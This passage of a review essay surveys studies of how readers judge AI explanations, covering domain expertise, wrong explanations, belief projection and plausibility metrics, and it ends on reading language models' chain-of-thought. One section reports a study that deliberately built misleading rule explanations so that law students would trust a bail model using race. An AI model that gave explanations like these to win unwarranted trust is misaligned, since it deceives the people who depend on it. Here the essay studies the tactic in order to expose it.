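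More educated participants did slightly better on the undecidable statements, while a technical background made no significant difference. Neither is domain knowledge, and medical knowledge might not have helped. To avoid the mistake with the chart, a reader has to know what such a chart can show, and a cardiologist may not know that. A doctor who knows that glucose matters in diabetes might even be quicker to assume that the system gives it the most weight. *Explanation Navigator* (2026) cites earlier studies in which expert users also made wrong assumptions about explanation methods.

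Xuan, Sokol and colleagues (2025), in *Leveraging Complementary AI Explanations to Mitigate Misunderstanding in XAI*, propose pairing explanations to keep readers from filling gaps in one explanation with wrong assumptions. A patient who reads that lower blood pressure and more exercise would have changed a prediction of heart attack risk may assume that these are the biggest factors. A second explanation listing each factor's contribution would show that cholesterol matters more. The team has not yet tested this on readers, and the interviews in *Explanation Navigator* give some reason for doubt. People who received several explanations did not automatically understand what each one covered, so that study's researchers built a conversational guide to correct their misunderstandings.

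### The illusion of explanatory depth

People also overestimate how well they understand ordinary things. In experiments that Rozenblit and Keil published in 2002, people rated their understanding of devices such as crossbows, wrote out how the devices work, and then rated themselves again, usually lower. Rozenblit and Keil called this the illusion of explanatory depth. The illusion is stronger for knowledge of how things work than for facts, procedures or film plots.

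*I Think I Get Your Point, AI!* (Chromik, Eiband and colleagues, 2021) summarizes four proposed causes. People overestimate how much they will remember of what they have seen. They mistake being able to name the main parts of a system for knowing how the parts work. They can't easily tell how far they are from a complete explanation, because it is unclear what one would contain. They also rarely practise giving explanations. The second cause could easily affect the patient in the medical case. After reading the paragraph about iron, she can use the words "ferritin" and "haemoglobin" correctly, and this may feel like understanding why she is tired.

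Chromik and colleagues tested the illusion on AI explanations, with 107 people online and another 40 whom a moderator supervised by video call. Participants saw a table of 16 loan requests, each with an AI's prediction of how likely the borrower was to default. Shading in the table marked how far each detail, such as a borrower's credit history, raised or lowered the predicted risk. The participants rated their understanding of the AI from 1 to 7 after each step:

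| Step | Online | Supervised |
|---|---|---|
| Seeing predictions without explanations | 4.33 | – |
| Exploring the explanations | 4.75 | 4.60 |
| Writing down how the AI works | 4.61 | 3.95 |
| Answering eight questions about its predictions | 4.63 | 4.10 |
| Seeing their own test results | 3.64 | 3.73 |

After seeing their results, 72% of the online participants and 63% of the supervised ones lowered the rating they had given after exploring the explanations. This was reasonable, since they answered fewer than three of the eight questions correctly on average, and guessing would have given 1.9.

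Only the supervised group showed the illusion in its original form, where trying to explain makes people doubt themselves. The online participants stayed about as confident after writing their explanations. They lowered their ratings only when they learned how badly they had done, as almost anyone would. The supervised participants spent 10.9 minutes writing, compared with 6.7 minutes for the online participants, so they may have tried harder. Asking readers to restate an AI explanation in their own words may therefore not make them more careful, because most readers have no moderator watching.

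The online group also rated its understanding at 4.33 before seeing any explanations. On this scale, a 4 meant that people thought they knew the relative importance of the details. Most of the overconfidence therefore existed already, and the explanations added a little to it.

These participants overestimated their knowledge of the AI, while Rozenblit and Keil's participants overestimated their knowledge of the world. Readers of an AI explanation can do both, and either mistake will likely lead them to stop checking its coherence early, because they feel they have understood.

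### Wrong explanations and readers who cannot check them

In *Don't Be Fooled*, Spitzer, Holstein and colleagues (2025) tested what happens when readers lack the knowledge to see that an explanation is wrong. They asked 160 people to classify photographs of buildings as Art Nouveau, Art Deco or Georgian, which most people cannot do well. One group of 40 worked alone. The other three groups saw an AI's answer, which was always right. One of these groups got no explanation, one got a correct explanation and one got a wrong explanation.

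OpenAI's GPT-4o wrote the explanations, and the researchers checked them. The wrong ones named the right style but justified it with another style's features. The researchers left out features that participants could rule out by looking at the picture, so participants could spot the error only if they knew the styles. Participants had read a description of each style at the start and could reopen it with one click.

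After classifying 12 buildings with AI help, everyone classified six more alone and then described the three styles in writing. A language model scored these descriptions, and its scores agreed fairly well with those of two human raters.

| Group | Accuracy with AI help | Accuracy alone afterwards | Score for describing the styles |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 60.8% | 51.3% | 57.2% |
| AI answer only | 87.9% | 65.4% | 62.4% |
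| Answer and correct explanation | 92.5% | 72.5% | 60.0% |
| Answer and wrong explanation | 86.0% | 63.3% | 54.6% |

The people with wrong explanations described the styles significantly worse than those who had seen only the answers, which suggests that they absorbed some of the false reasons. But their descriptions were not significantly worse than those of the group with correct explanations or the group without AI, and their later accuracy was not significantly lower than any other group's. The data therefore do not establish Spitzer and colleagues' claim that wrong explanations impair people's later ability to do the task.

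The first column suggests that some readers noticed a problem. The AI's answers were equally accurate in both explanation groups, but people followed them significantly less often when the explanation was wrong. The readers who noticed may have remembered or reopened the descriptions of the styles. General trust in the AI was barely lower with wrong explanations (47% of the maximum) than with correct ones (49%), and it was 45% with no explanations.

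Earlier experiments had also used explanations that were either right or wrong. In one, Morrison and colleagues (2024) had people identify birds with an AI's help. As Spitzer and colleagues describe it, wrong explanations led people without prior knowledge to rely on the AI inappropriately. *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (Baer, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) later summarized the same study as showing that wrong explanations lowered accuracy, particularly among non-experts. The gap-filling account predicts this, but missing knowledge cannot explain every case. Cabitza and colleagues (2024) found that mismatched explanations also misled people solving logic puzzles, where a reader can in principle check an explanation against the puzzle itself.

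Baer and colleagues varied how correct the explanations were in an invented task where neither domain knowledge nor intuition could help. Their 200 participants saw jagged curves that an AI supposedly sorted into two classes. One short stretch of each curve determined its class, with a peak for class A and a valley for class B. Random peaks and valleys of similar size surrounded this stretch, so participants needed the explanation, a coloured band over the curve, to know where to look. The band covered exactly the right stretch for one group, but the researchers shifted it for the others so that it covered only 85%, 70% or 55% of that stretch. After 20 practice curves with feedback, participants predicted the AI's answers for 20 more.

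| Correctness of the explanation | Correct predictions (chance is 50%) | Participants who could name the rule |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 69.0% | 14 of 51 |
| 85% | 62.5% | 17 of 51 |
| 70% | 54.4% | 4 of 50 |
| 55% | 52.5% | 2 of 48 |

An explanation that was 70% correct was therefore hardly more useful than one that was 55% correct. The result for explanations that were 85% correct is inconclusive, because the difference from fully correct ones could be due to chance or could be substantial. Among people given fully correct explanations, some predicted very well and others barely better than chance. In the 70% and 55% groups, nobody got more than three quarters of the predictions right.

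People's sense of understanding declined much less. In the group with fully correct explanations, 59% agreed that they understood how the AI worked, but so did 40% and 37% in the two groups whose predictions were close to chance. Self-ratings were related to accuracy only when the explanations were fully correct. These readers had no outside knowledge to compare the explanations with. Baer and colleagues suggest testing domain expertise in future experiments, because it might compensate for a partly wrong explanation.

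If readers miss an error because they don't know the fact that conflicts with it, someone else could supply that fact. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* tested a similar idea. High-school graduates judged an AI's answers to maths, physics and chemistry problems that were mostly too hard for them. Half of the answers were wrong. One group of 25 saw only the answers, another also saw an argument supporting each answer, and a third saw arguments for and against each one.

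The reported figures imply that people who saw only the answers accepted 61% of the right ones and 53% of the wrong ones. Adding an argument in favour raised these shares to 75% and 58%. With arguments on both sides, people accepted 68% of the right answers and 47% of the wrong ones. The groups were small, so a difference of a few points may be due to chance. Still, the pattern makes sense, because the argument against an answer can contain an objection the reader didn't know enough to raise.

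### Experts and novices compared

Senoner, Schallmoser and colleagues (2024), in *Explainable AI improves task performance in human–AI collaboration*, found only a small difference between how much experts and novices gain from AI explanations, although the experiments with wrong explanations suggest that experts should gain more. In 2021, 48 workers at a Siemens factory, with nearly 14 years of experience on average, inspected 200 photographs of circuit boards for defects. All saw an AI's quality score for each board, and half also saw a heatmap, a form of feature attribution that colours the area where the AI detects a possible defect.

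The heatmaps raised the factory workers' balanced accuracy from 88.6% to 96.3%, a gain of 7.7 percentage points. (Balanced accuracy is the average of the accuracy on faultless boards and that on defective ones.) When Senoner and colleagues repeated the experiment with online workers who had no experience of the job, the gain was 6.3 points. The 95% confidence intervals, 3.3 to 12.0 for the factory workers and 2.8 to 9.7 for the online workers, overlap so much that there is no real evidence that experts benefited more. This may be because a layperson can probably see that a component is missing once a heatmap has drawn attention to the right corner of the circuit board.

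A second experiment, with 113 radiologists in 2024, shows a limit of expertise. They looked for lung lesions in 50 chest X-rays, and heatmaps raised their balanced accuracy from 79.1% to 83.8% because they followed the AI more often when it was right. When the AI was wrong, radiologists overruled it 50.8% of the time with heatmaps and 57.7% without. The factory workers, in contrast, overruled wrong predictions more often with heatmaps (96.9%) than without (86.4%). Highlighting a shadow on an X-ray doesn't show whether it is a lesion, so the heatmap may persuade radiologists more than it helps them check the AI. Judging by the accuracy figures, the AI was wrong on only about five images in each experiment, so the rates of overruling wrong predictions depend heavily on which images those were.

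Novices can also gain more from explanations than experts do. Förster, Broder and colleagues (2024), in *Tell me more, tell me more*, had 573 people guess which city a street photograph came from and then showed them an AI's answer, with or without an explanation. The explanations improved learning among people who started with less knowledge. They had more to learn, and a correct explanation can teach readers even when they couldn't have checked it themselves.

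Readers who know less about a subject can gain more from a correct explanation, but they are also less able to detect a wrong one. Which effect is larger should depend on how often the AI is right. This may be one reason why medical studies disagree about whether AI help benefits experts or non-experts more. *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine*, a review, found 34 studies that examined expertise. AI help improved the performance of both groups about equally in nine of them, of non-experts more in six and of experts more in two. Most of these comparisons concern AI help in general, which may or may not include an explanation.

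In *Deep Learning–Assisted Diagnosis of Middle Ear Diseases in Otoendoscopy*, doctors diagnosed ear diseases from images and then saw an AI's diagnosis. When the two differed, professors accepted the AI's diagnosis in 66% of cases, senior residents in 84% and junior residents in 80%. The professors were more sceptical of the AI, but not noticeably better at choosing when to reject its diagnosis. When they rejected it, their final diagnosis was right in 11 of 26 cases, compared with 14 of 30 for the senior residents.

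Experts did worse in *Artificial Intelligence‐assisted Endoscopy and Examiner Confidence*, where doctors examined patients' images for a disease of the gullet. Even when the AI's suggestion was correct, experts were more likely than non-experts to switch from a correct diagnosis to a wrong one. Non-experts more often switched from wrong to correct. In *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems*, wrong advice lowered dermatologists' accuracy by 7%, while correct advice raised it by 3%. The change in accuracy did not differ significantly between early-career and established dermatologists.

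*Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* isolated the effect of explaining an AI's advice by giving 76 dermatologists the AI's predictions, first alone and later with explanations. Their average balanced accuracy rose from 79.9% to 82.7% when explanations were added. However, only 34 of them improved, while 20 got worse and 22 did not change, so explanations can mislead trained specialists too.

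Even experts who are asked to look for errors miss many. In *EduPanel* (2026), researchers planted errors in an AI's assessments of teaching videos and asked experts to check the assessments. The experts caught 44% of the errors and wrongly flagged 10% of the correct assessments. They also seldom revised their own ratings of the videos, whether the AI was right (17% of ratings) or wrong (21%). Keeping a rating is not necessarily a failing, since an expert who has spotted the AI's mistake has no reason to move towards it.

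Experts also differ widely from one another. *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work* (2026) studied eight experts and twelve novices who built predictive models with an AI's help while thinking aloud, then took a test of how well they understood the result. The experts averaged 51%, more than twice the novices' score, and no novice scored above 60%. But three of the eight experts scored zero. The novices' work was also more complete, so how finished it looked was a poor guide to how well they understood it. The sample is too small for the exact figures to mean much, but the spread fits the idea that knowledge helps only readers who use it. The experts who scored zero may have known enough to check the AI's work but not done so.

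In *Is Passive Expertise-Based Personalization Enough?* (2025), people took a test with the help of an AI assistant. Experts mostly used it to confirm what they already thought, and they were more likely to recognize and ignore its false statements. Novices and intermediates used it to learn, and often didn't recognize the false statements. If experts form their own answer first, they can compare the AI's statements with it, and that habit may protect them as much as their knowledge does.

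### Measuring domain knowledge

Almost every study above defines an expert differently, and each definition brings in something other than knowledge.

| Measure | What it can mix up with knowledge |
|---|---|
| Job title or years of experience | Seniority, confidence, routine, motivation |
| Quiz or pretest | Luck if it is short, and a reminder of relevant facts |
| Self-rating | Confidence |
| Teaching facts beforehand | Fresh memory, and a hint about what to check |
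| Familiar or unfamiliar material | How easy the material is to see and remember |
| Invented task | Confusion about a strange format |

Job title is the most common measure in medicine and probably the crudest. *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis* found no significant difference in accuracy between radiography students and qualified radiographers. One explanation it offers is that experience varied widely within both groups, so a newly qualified radiographer may have been about as accurate as a final-year student. The dermatologists in the study of reliance had between 0 and 50 years of experience, a range that a single cutoff at five years hardly captures. Senoner and colleagues' factory workers differed from the online workers in knowledge, but they also took part at their own workplace, on products they were familiar with, and without extra pay. Experience also makes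 a task less tiring, so experts may notice more because they have more attention left over.

A quiz measures knowledge more directly if its questions are about the right subject. Spitzer and colleagues had everyone classify six buildings before the main task. The answers showed that the four groups started out about equal, but six answers are too few to rank individuals. Xuan and colleagues gave participants a four-question test of graph reading. People who scored higher did slightly worse on the decidable statements. This is hard to explain, but it suggests that a general skill is a poor substitute for knowledge of the subject.

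Self-ratings of knowledge are easy to collect, but they can be distorted by the same misjudgments researchers want to study. If people with little knowledge tend to overrate it, some of them are classed as experts, and the difference between the groups shrinks. The melanoma study compared dermatologists by self-rated expertise, which is less risky than asking laypeople to rate themselves because specialists get some feedback on their diagnoses.

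Some systems try to infer how much people know from how they write. *Is Passive Expertise-Based Personalization Enough?* found that novices' questions to the assistant were longer, contained more jargon and looked more expert than experts' questions, apparently because novices repeated the wording of the test questions. A system that relied on these cues would give novices the short, technical answers meant for experts.

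Researchers can avoid some of these problems by controlling how familiar the material is. Ford and Keane (2022), in *Explaining Classifications to Non-Experts*, showed 96 people an AI's classifications of handwritten digits, explained with similar examples. The digits were either familiar or from Kannada, an Indian script the participants did not know. Familiarity changed how long people took and how correct and helpful they found the explanations. This method doesn't require specialists, because nearly everyone is an expert in their own digits. But an unfamiliar script is also harder to take in at a glance, so part of the effect could be perceptual. The study also predates the wide use of chatbots, and its results may not apply to written explanations.

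Baer and colleagues used an invented task for which participants had no domain knowledge, so their study can show what readers do without such knowledge but not how they use it when they have it. When asked what pattern the AI used, 23 of the 200 participants described only the coloured band and not the curve beneath it. Some of them may have misunderstood the explanation's format, which is a different problem from lacking domain knowledge.

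Teaching facts beforehand would be a more direct test. Researchers could tell a random half of the readers that an underactive thyroid causes weight gain, then show everyone the iron explanation and the patient's record. Any difference between the halves would come from that one fact. But people who have just read about the thyroid will probably be thinking of it, whereas a doctor who learned the fact years ago may not be. Mixing in a dozen irrelevant facts, or waiting a week, would reduce this effect.

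A coherence check depends on whether the reader knows the particular fact that conflicts with the explanation, and hardly any of these measures capture that. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* came closest, by asking participants about each problem separately. Those who said they knew an answer at once had to give it before they saw the AI's. The AI's step-by-step reasoning, or a summary of it, helped most on problems that participants found familiar, while arguments for and against the answer helped most on problems they felt unable to solve.

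In the medical case, a researcher could have doctors judge the iron explanation and then ask them what causes weight gain in a tired patient. Asking afterwards avoids giving them a hint. Doctors who accepted the explanation and can't name the thyroid as a cause lacked the knowledge. If they name it at once, they had the knowledge but either didn't recall it in time or didn't think it mattered, so more medical training would probably not have helped them.

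## When readers test the AI against their own beliefs

Medical knowledge is good evidence about why a patient is tired, but doctors reading an AI's explanation easily use it to judge how the AI reached its diagnosis too, even though it is poor evidence about that.

Agreement with a belief supports a claim only if true claims agree with that belief more often than false ones do. A doctor's beliefs about the body mostly meet this condition. Suppose 95% of true statements about iron fit what the doctor believes, but only 10% of false ones do. Then 90% of false statements don't fit, compared with 5% of true ones, which makes a poor fit 18 times as common among false statements. If the explanation claimed that low iron makes people gain weight, the doctor could reject it with some confidence.

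Statements about how the AI reached its output don't meet the condition. The paragraph about iron fits medical knowledge whether or not the AI used the ferritin value. If the AI had relied only on the presence of a test, a faithful account of its reasoning would conflict with that knowledge.

Readers nevertheless do use their own beliefs to work out what an AI is doing, and one theory predicts how.

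### Belief projection

Yang, Folke and Shafto (2022), in *A Psychological Theory of Explainability*, propose that people treat an AI like a person they know little about, and assume that it thinks as they do. They call this belief projection. Their theory covers saliency maps, which are heatmaps of the parts of an image that most influenced an AI's classification. It has three steps:

1. The reader decides what the image shows and guesses that the AI decided the same.
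2. For each possible answer, the reader imagines which parts of the image they would point to as the reason.
3. The reader compares the AI's map with each imagined map, and shifts the guess towards the answer whose imagined map is more similar.

Yang and colleagues express the shift with Bayes' rule:

$$P(c \mid e, x) = \frac{p(e \mid c, x)\,P(c \mid x)}{\sum_{c'} p(e \mid c', x)\,P(c' \mid x)}$$

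Here $x$ is the image, $e$ is the map and $c$ is a possible answer. $P(c \mid x)$ is how likely the reader thought it was, before seeing the map, that the AI had chosen $c$. The term $p(e \mid c, x)$ is how likely the reader would be to give this map as their own explanation for $c$. It depends on the similarity between the AI's map and the imagined one:

$$p(e \mid c, x) = \lambda \exp\left[-\lambda\,(1 - sim)\right]$$

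The similarity $sim$ is 0 if the two maps highlight entirely different places and 1 if they have the same pattern. The parameter $\lambda$ sets how strongly readers react to differences, and is the only parameter Yang and colleagues fitted to the data. The exponential form comes from the psychologist Roger Shepard, who found that people's tendency to generalize from one thing to another falls off roughly exponentially as the two become less alike.

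With only two possible answers, A and B, the formula reduces to

$$\text{new odds of A} = \text{old odds of A} \times \exp\left[\lambda\,(sim_A - sim_B)\right]$$

In one of the study's images, the choice was between a toaster and a quill. Suppose a reader is 70% sure that the AI answered "toaster", so the odds are 7 to 3. Suppose also that the AI's map has a similarity of 0.2 to the one the reader would have drawn for a toaster and 0.8 to the one for a quill, and that $\lambda$ is 3. Multiplying the odds by exp(−1.8), or about 0.17, lowers the reader's confidence in "toaster" to 28%.

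To test the theory, Yang and colleagues used 89 photographs, of which the AI had classified 30 correctly and 59 wrongly. Participants guessed which of two labels the AI had given each photograph. A group of 41 people saw no maps, and their average answers served as the starting guesses. Two other groups, of 65 and 72 people, drew around the parts of each image that mattered for one label or the other, and their drawings served as the imagined maps. The researchers then used the theory to predict the answers of 46 people who did see the AI's maps.

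When people predicted the AI's answer without a map, they chose the correct label in 73% of trials, although the AI had chosen it for only a third of the photographs. This fits belief projection, but people may also have assumed that AI systems are usually right. The maps raised the share of correct predictions by about 14 percentage points for photographs the AI had got wrong and lowered it by about 3 points for those it had got right. For 33 of the 89 photographs, people predicted the AI's answer less accurately with the map than without it.

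Across the photographs, the theory's predictions had a rank correlation of 0.86 with people's actual performance. Yang and colleagues did not plan this test in advance, and the figure makes the theory look more precise than it is, because part of the correlation comes from the starting guesses, which were measured from people's answers to the same photographs. Better evidence is that the full theory predicted the answers significantly more accurately than the starting guesses alone. A version in which the reaction to similarity did not steadily increase did about as badly as one that ignored the maps.

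These figures are all group averages, and the people who drew the maps were not the ones who interpreted them. The study therefore shows that a map's distance from a typical human explanation predicts how a typical reader will interpret it, but not that each reader imagines an explanation and compares it with the map.

If the theory is right, readers will notice an AI's mistake when the AI used a strange part of the input, but not when it used the right part and drew the wrong conclusion from it. In the iron case, a heatmap would highlight the ferritin field of the record whether the AI used the ferritin value or only the fact that the test was done. The doctor would have highlighted the same field, and so would conclude that the AI reasons like a doctor.

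### When the explanation conflicts with the reader's belief

A conflict with their beliefs could make readers think harder or simply distract them. Wan, Belo and colleagues (2024), in *The Duet of Representations and How Explanations Exacerbate It*, studied such a conflict at a public employment service in the European Union. Counsellors there judge whether each newly registered person is likely to be out of work for a year or more. From October 2019 to June 2020, an AI gave them a risk rating of low, medium or high, which they could overrule. At three job centres, 79 counsellors also saw the six features that had contributed most to the rating. At three others, 77 saw only the rating and a risk score.

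Wan and colleagues inferred the counsellors' beliefs from the ratings that counsellors without explanations had changed, rather than asking them directly. These counsellors tended to lower the rating of people with a college education, so they apparently thought that college protects against long unemployment. In the AI's ratings, however, a college education was associated with higher risk.

For 5,728 people whom the AI had rated as high-risk, Wan and colleagues compared the counsellors' final judgements with what later happened. Explanations that did not list college education lowered accuracy by 3.5 percentage points. When explanations listed it, accuracy fell by a further 10.4 points, mostly in cases where counsellors overruled the AI. Compared with other explanations, listing college education also made counsellors more confident when they kept the AI's rating and less confident when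 they changed it.

Wan and colleagues suggest that the explanation drew the counsellors' attention to the one feature they disagreed with and away from the rest of the file. Their regression results fit this. When counsellors saw no explanations, the ratings they overruled generally ended up 43 points less accurate than the ratings they kept. The gap was only 16 points for people whose explanation would have listed college education, so the counsellors' belief about college seems to have had some merit. When the explanation was visible, that gap grew to more than 27 points. The counsellors may have applied their belief more selectively when no explanation provoked them to defend it.

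However, nobody measured attention. The experiment also randomized only six job centres, so other differences between them could explain part of the result, and it tested only one belief. Wan and colleagues acknowledge that a conflict could improve decisions if people know something the AI does not, and that an organization can't tell in advance whether it will help or hurt.

The counsellors' explanations listed college education without giving a reason why it should raise the risk. *Influence of context on users' views about explanations for decision-tree predictions* (Maruf, Zukerman and colleagues, 2023) tested explanations that directly address conflicts with readers' expectations. In one example, an AI decides whether a child gets a place at a childcare centre. The child already has good childcare, so a reader might expect the waiting list, but the AI predicts priority acceptance. A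 basic explanation would list the features that led to the prediction. The longer version starts with the fact that children with good childcare are more often put on the waiting list (54%) than given priority (11%). It then adds that the AI has learned an exception for children of average health whose parents have demanding jobs.

The 83 participants judged either childcare cases or customers of a telephone company. They mostly preferred the longer explanations, especially when the prediction differed from their own guess. When it differed in the childcare cases, participants rated the longer explanation 3.61 out of 5 for helping them understand the AI's reasoning, and the basic one 2.66. When the prediction matched their guess, the ratings were 3.61 and 3.20, and people were more likely to find irrelevant or misleading material in the longer version.

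These are ratings, so they don't show whether people made better decisions. In the childcare cases, the longer explanations also made people more willing to act on the AI's prediction, which is an improvement only if the prediction is right. Some readers may have just liked the extra detail, since the longer explanations had 60 words and the basic ones had 29. Maruf and colleagues also based the longer explanations on what statistics in the data would lead a reader to expect, not on the participants' own guesses. A follow-up study could give employment counsellors this kind of explanation and test whether their accuracy recovers.

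### Acceptable explanations of a biased model

Explanations that agree with readers' beliefs can do more damage than ones that conflict with them. Lakkaraju and Bastani (2019), in *How do I fool you?*, set out to make people trust a model they would have rejected if they had seen how it worked. They first asked 47 law students which of 37 facts about a defendant should count in a decision about bail. The top facts to leave out were race and gender, and the top facts to include were earlier jail terms and failures to appear in court.

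Lakkaraju and Bastani then built a model that did the opposite. It used race, gender and other facts to predict whether a defendant would flee or commit another crime, and ignored earlier jail terms and missed court dates. They also built three explanations of it, each a set of readable rules that imitated the model's predictions. All three scored very high on fidelity, the usual measure of accuracy, which is the share of cases in which the rules give the same answer as the model. In the main study, 41 of the students each saw either the model itself or one explanation, and said whether they would trust the model enough to deploy it.

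| What the students saw | Fidelity | Would trust the model |
|---|---|---|
| The model itself | 100% | 9.1% |
| Rules with race and gender, and with jail terms and missed court dates | 98.9% | 10% |
| Rules with none of these four facts | 97.3% | 70% |
| Rules with jail terms and missed court dates, but not race or gender | 98.2% | 88% |

Only about ten people saw each version, so the exact percentages are unreliable, but the difference between 10% and 88% is too large to dismiss. Although the students had been told that the explanations showed correlations, not causes, most still took the absence of race from the rules as a sign that the model did not use race.

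The rules could leave out race because other facts about a defendant partly reveal it. Lakkaraju and Bastani prove that an explanation can mislead even with 100% fidelity, when its predictions always match the model's. If two facts always go together in the data, the model can use the forbidden one while the explanation cites the permitted one. The model and the explanation then give the same answer for every defendant, so comparing their predictions on such data cannot show that the explanation cites the wrong fact.

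The students' standard was sound, since they rejected the model whenever they could see that it used race, but the misleading rules left out the information they needed. In a small follow-up, six other students could ask for different explanations of the same model, including how it treated defendants of different races, and only one trusted it.

This deception was deliberate, but a method that favours explanations people find reasonable could produce similar results unintentionally. This possibility has led to a dispute about how to evaluate explanations.

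### The dispute over plausibility

*Why is plausibility surprisingly problematic as an XAI criterion?* (2023) cites a review of 312 papers that proposed new explanation methods. Of the 181 that evaluated their method with numbers, 68 measured plausibility, making it the most popular of twelve criteria. Usually, people mark the parts of an image or text that they consider important, and a computer calculates how much the AI explanation's highlighting overlaps with theirs, so no reader judges the explanation itself.

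The strongest reason for the practice is that plausible explanations are easier to understand. If an AI labels a photograph "bee" and the heatmap covers the features people use to tell bees from flies, a reader can see at once how those features lead to the answer. The reader learns nothing from a heatmap that covers a patch with no obvious meaning. The 2023 paper argues against plausibility as a criterion but accepts this point. It also accepts that training a model to produce plausible explanations can improve it by teaching it to use the same features as people.

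The paper responds that a reader can understand an explanation without finding it plausible. In its counterexample, the heatmap covers the flowers around a bee, and a line of text identifies the flowers as the evidence. Flowers are a poor basis for recognizing a bee, so the explanation would score poorly on plausibility. Yet a reader understands it and learns that the model may fail on a bee without flowers. A researcher who chose explanation methods by their plausibility would tend to reject one that produced such warnings.

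The paper also objects to treating human explanations as the correct answer when testing an explanation method. Such a method is an instrument for observing a model, like a telescope or an MRI scanner, and should be judged by whether it shows what the model did. People's own reasons for calling something a bee can't establish that. If training makes the model reason more like people, the explanations become more plausible because the model changed, not because the method improved.

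Its most practical objection concerns decisions. Suppose an AI is right in a share $m$ of cases, a person working alone is right in a share $h$, and the person accepts the AI's advice with probability $a$. If plausibility alone determines acceptance, and explanations are equally plausible for right and wrong advice, then

$$\text{accuracy together} = a\,m + (1-a)\,h$$

This is a weighted average of the two accuracies, so it can never exceed the better one. If the AI is right 80% of the time, the person is right 70% of the time and the acceptance rate is 90%, the result is 79%. Making every explanation more plausible only brings the result closer to 80%, which the AI would have achieved alone.

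The result changes if explanations are more plausible when the AI is right. Suppose the person accepts 95% of right advice and 40% of wrong advice, and is right in 70% of the cases where they reject it. Accuracy rises to 87%. The calculation leaves out everything else that readers use to decide, such as their own certainty, but it shows why a method should make explanations more plausible for right advice than for wrong advice, rather than maximize their average plausibility.

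Some data support the assumption that the plausibility of an AI's explanation influences whether people accept its answer. In one study, 35 neurosurgeons graded brain tumours from scans, saw an AI's answer with a heatmap, and rated how closely the heatmap matched their clinical judgement. The average rating was 6.45 out of 10 for the 649 decisions that agreed with the AI and 3.82 for the 95 that did not. The paper interprets this as an effect of plausibility on trust, after allowing for how easy each scan was. But surgeons who already agreed with the AI had reason to find its heatmap sensible, so their agreement may partly explain the higher ratings.

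The paper also compared 16 explanation methods on one tumour-grading task. Methods with more plausible explanations on average also produced more misleading ones. This is partly true by definition, because the paper defines a misleading explanation as a highly plausible one for a prediction that is probably wrong. Any method that makes all its explanations more plausible will produce more misleading ones. Still, this is a real drawback of choosing methods by plausibility.

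Plausibility seems to be a poor measure of explanation methods, because a method can score well by describing what people think instead of what the model did. But plausibility can still be useful to readers. *Why is plausibility surprisingly problematic as an XAI criterion?* itself recommends measuring how well plausibility tracks the quality of the AI's decisions. For the 16 methods, an earlier study found a correlation of only about 0.3 to 0.4.

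### Well-rated explanations that did not help

Written explanations raise the same problem, because language models are good at producing text that scores well on plausibility and coherence. In *Quality Without Usefulness*, Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues (2026) tested whether such text helps readers judge a forecast. The readers were language models, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1, so the results are at most a hint of what people would do.

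The forecasts were of a French household's weekly electricity use. The same two language models wrote a short explanation of each forecast, using the forecast and numbers showing how much each input had contributed to it. In an earlier study, explanations produced this way were mostly rated above 4 out of 5 for quality. The judges then estimated how far off each forecast was by choosing one of four categories. All of them saw the inputs, the contributions and the forecasting model's overall accuracy. Some also saw the explanation, some saw an explanation written for a different week, and some saw no text.

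| Text shown | Correct estimates | Average confidence (1–5) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 45.0% | 3.81 |
| Explanation of this forecast | 47.9% | 3.95 |
| Explanation of a different week | 45.8% | 3.90 |

The differences in accuracy could easily be due to chance. The right explanation raised confidence significantly, and the wrong one raised it almost as much, though this increase just missed significance. Lukassen and colleagues conclude that the presence of text matters more than its content. But the increases were only about a tenth of a point, and in two of the other experiments the explanations did not raise confidence at all. Accuracy did not improve significantly in any of those experiments either, but the experiments were too small to rule out a modest benefit.

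Explanations had the largest effect when the researchers falsified the inputs, entering low consumption for recent weeks in winter and high consumption in summer. This made the forecasts unreliable, and the judges had to recognize that. They did so in 30% of cases without an explanation, but in only 15% with one. On normal weeks, explanations slightly increased the share of forecasts that judges correctly called reliable, from 95% to 98%. The explanations therefore seem to have made the judges more willing to call any forecast reliable.

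The explanations of the falsified weeks were faithful in that they described the numbers that had driven the forecast. But they presented those numbers as normal, although unusually low consumption in winter should have raised doubts. A person who pays heating bills might have noticed the anomaly, and an experiment with people would show whether a fluent explanation makes them overlook it.

### Judging a language model's written reasoning

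Before answering, many language models write out their reasoning step by step in what researchers call a chain of thought. It reads like a person thinking aloud, so readers are likely to interpret it as they would a person's reasoning. In *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts*, Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg (2025) tested whether people can tell which steps influenced later ones.

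The researchers took reasoning texts that two models, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen-3, had written for simple maths problems. To measure influence, they deleted one sentence, kept the others, and had the model rewrite a later sentence. If the later sentence's meaning changed, the deleted sentence counted as an influence on it. Each of 80 participants, all with at least a bachelor's degree, answered 50 questions. For each question, they had to pick which of four earlier sentences had influenced a marked one, and they were shown how the marked sentence would have begun without the influencing sentence.

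In one question, James runs three 60-metre sprints three times a week, and the marked sentence gives the length of each sprint as 60 metres. The correct choice among the four options is the model's remark that it will break the problem down step by step. Another option restates the problem, including the 60 metres, and looks like the obvious answer.

Participants were right 29% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. The best participant scored 48%. People with a science or technology background did no better than others, nor did those who took longer over a question. On half of the questions, at least 50% of participants chose the same answer, but these shared answers were right only 40% of the time. Scores were 38% for DeepSeek-R1 and 21%, below chance, for Qwen-3.

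This shows that people cannot reconstruct the process behind the text by reading it, but it is weaker evidence that they misunderstand the reasoning. Deleting the restatement of James's problem left the original problem in place, so the model could still find the 60 metres. The remark about breaking the problem down affected which sentence came next, but not whether that sentence was justified. Participants may have sensibly answered a different question, namely which sentence supports the marked one.

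A measure based on the final answer avoids this difficulty. Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026), in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, define a step's importance as its advantage:

$$A = P(\text{answer} \mid \text{text up to and including the step}) - P(\text{answer} \mid \text{text before the step})$$

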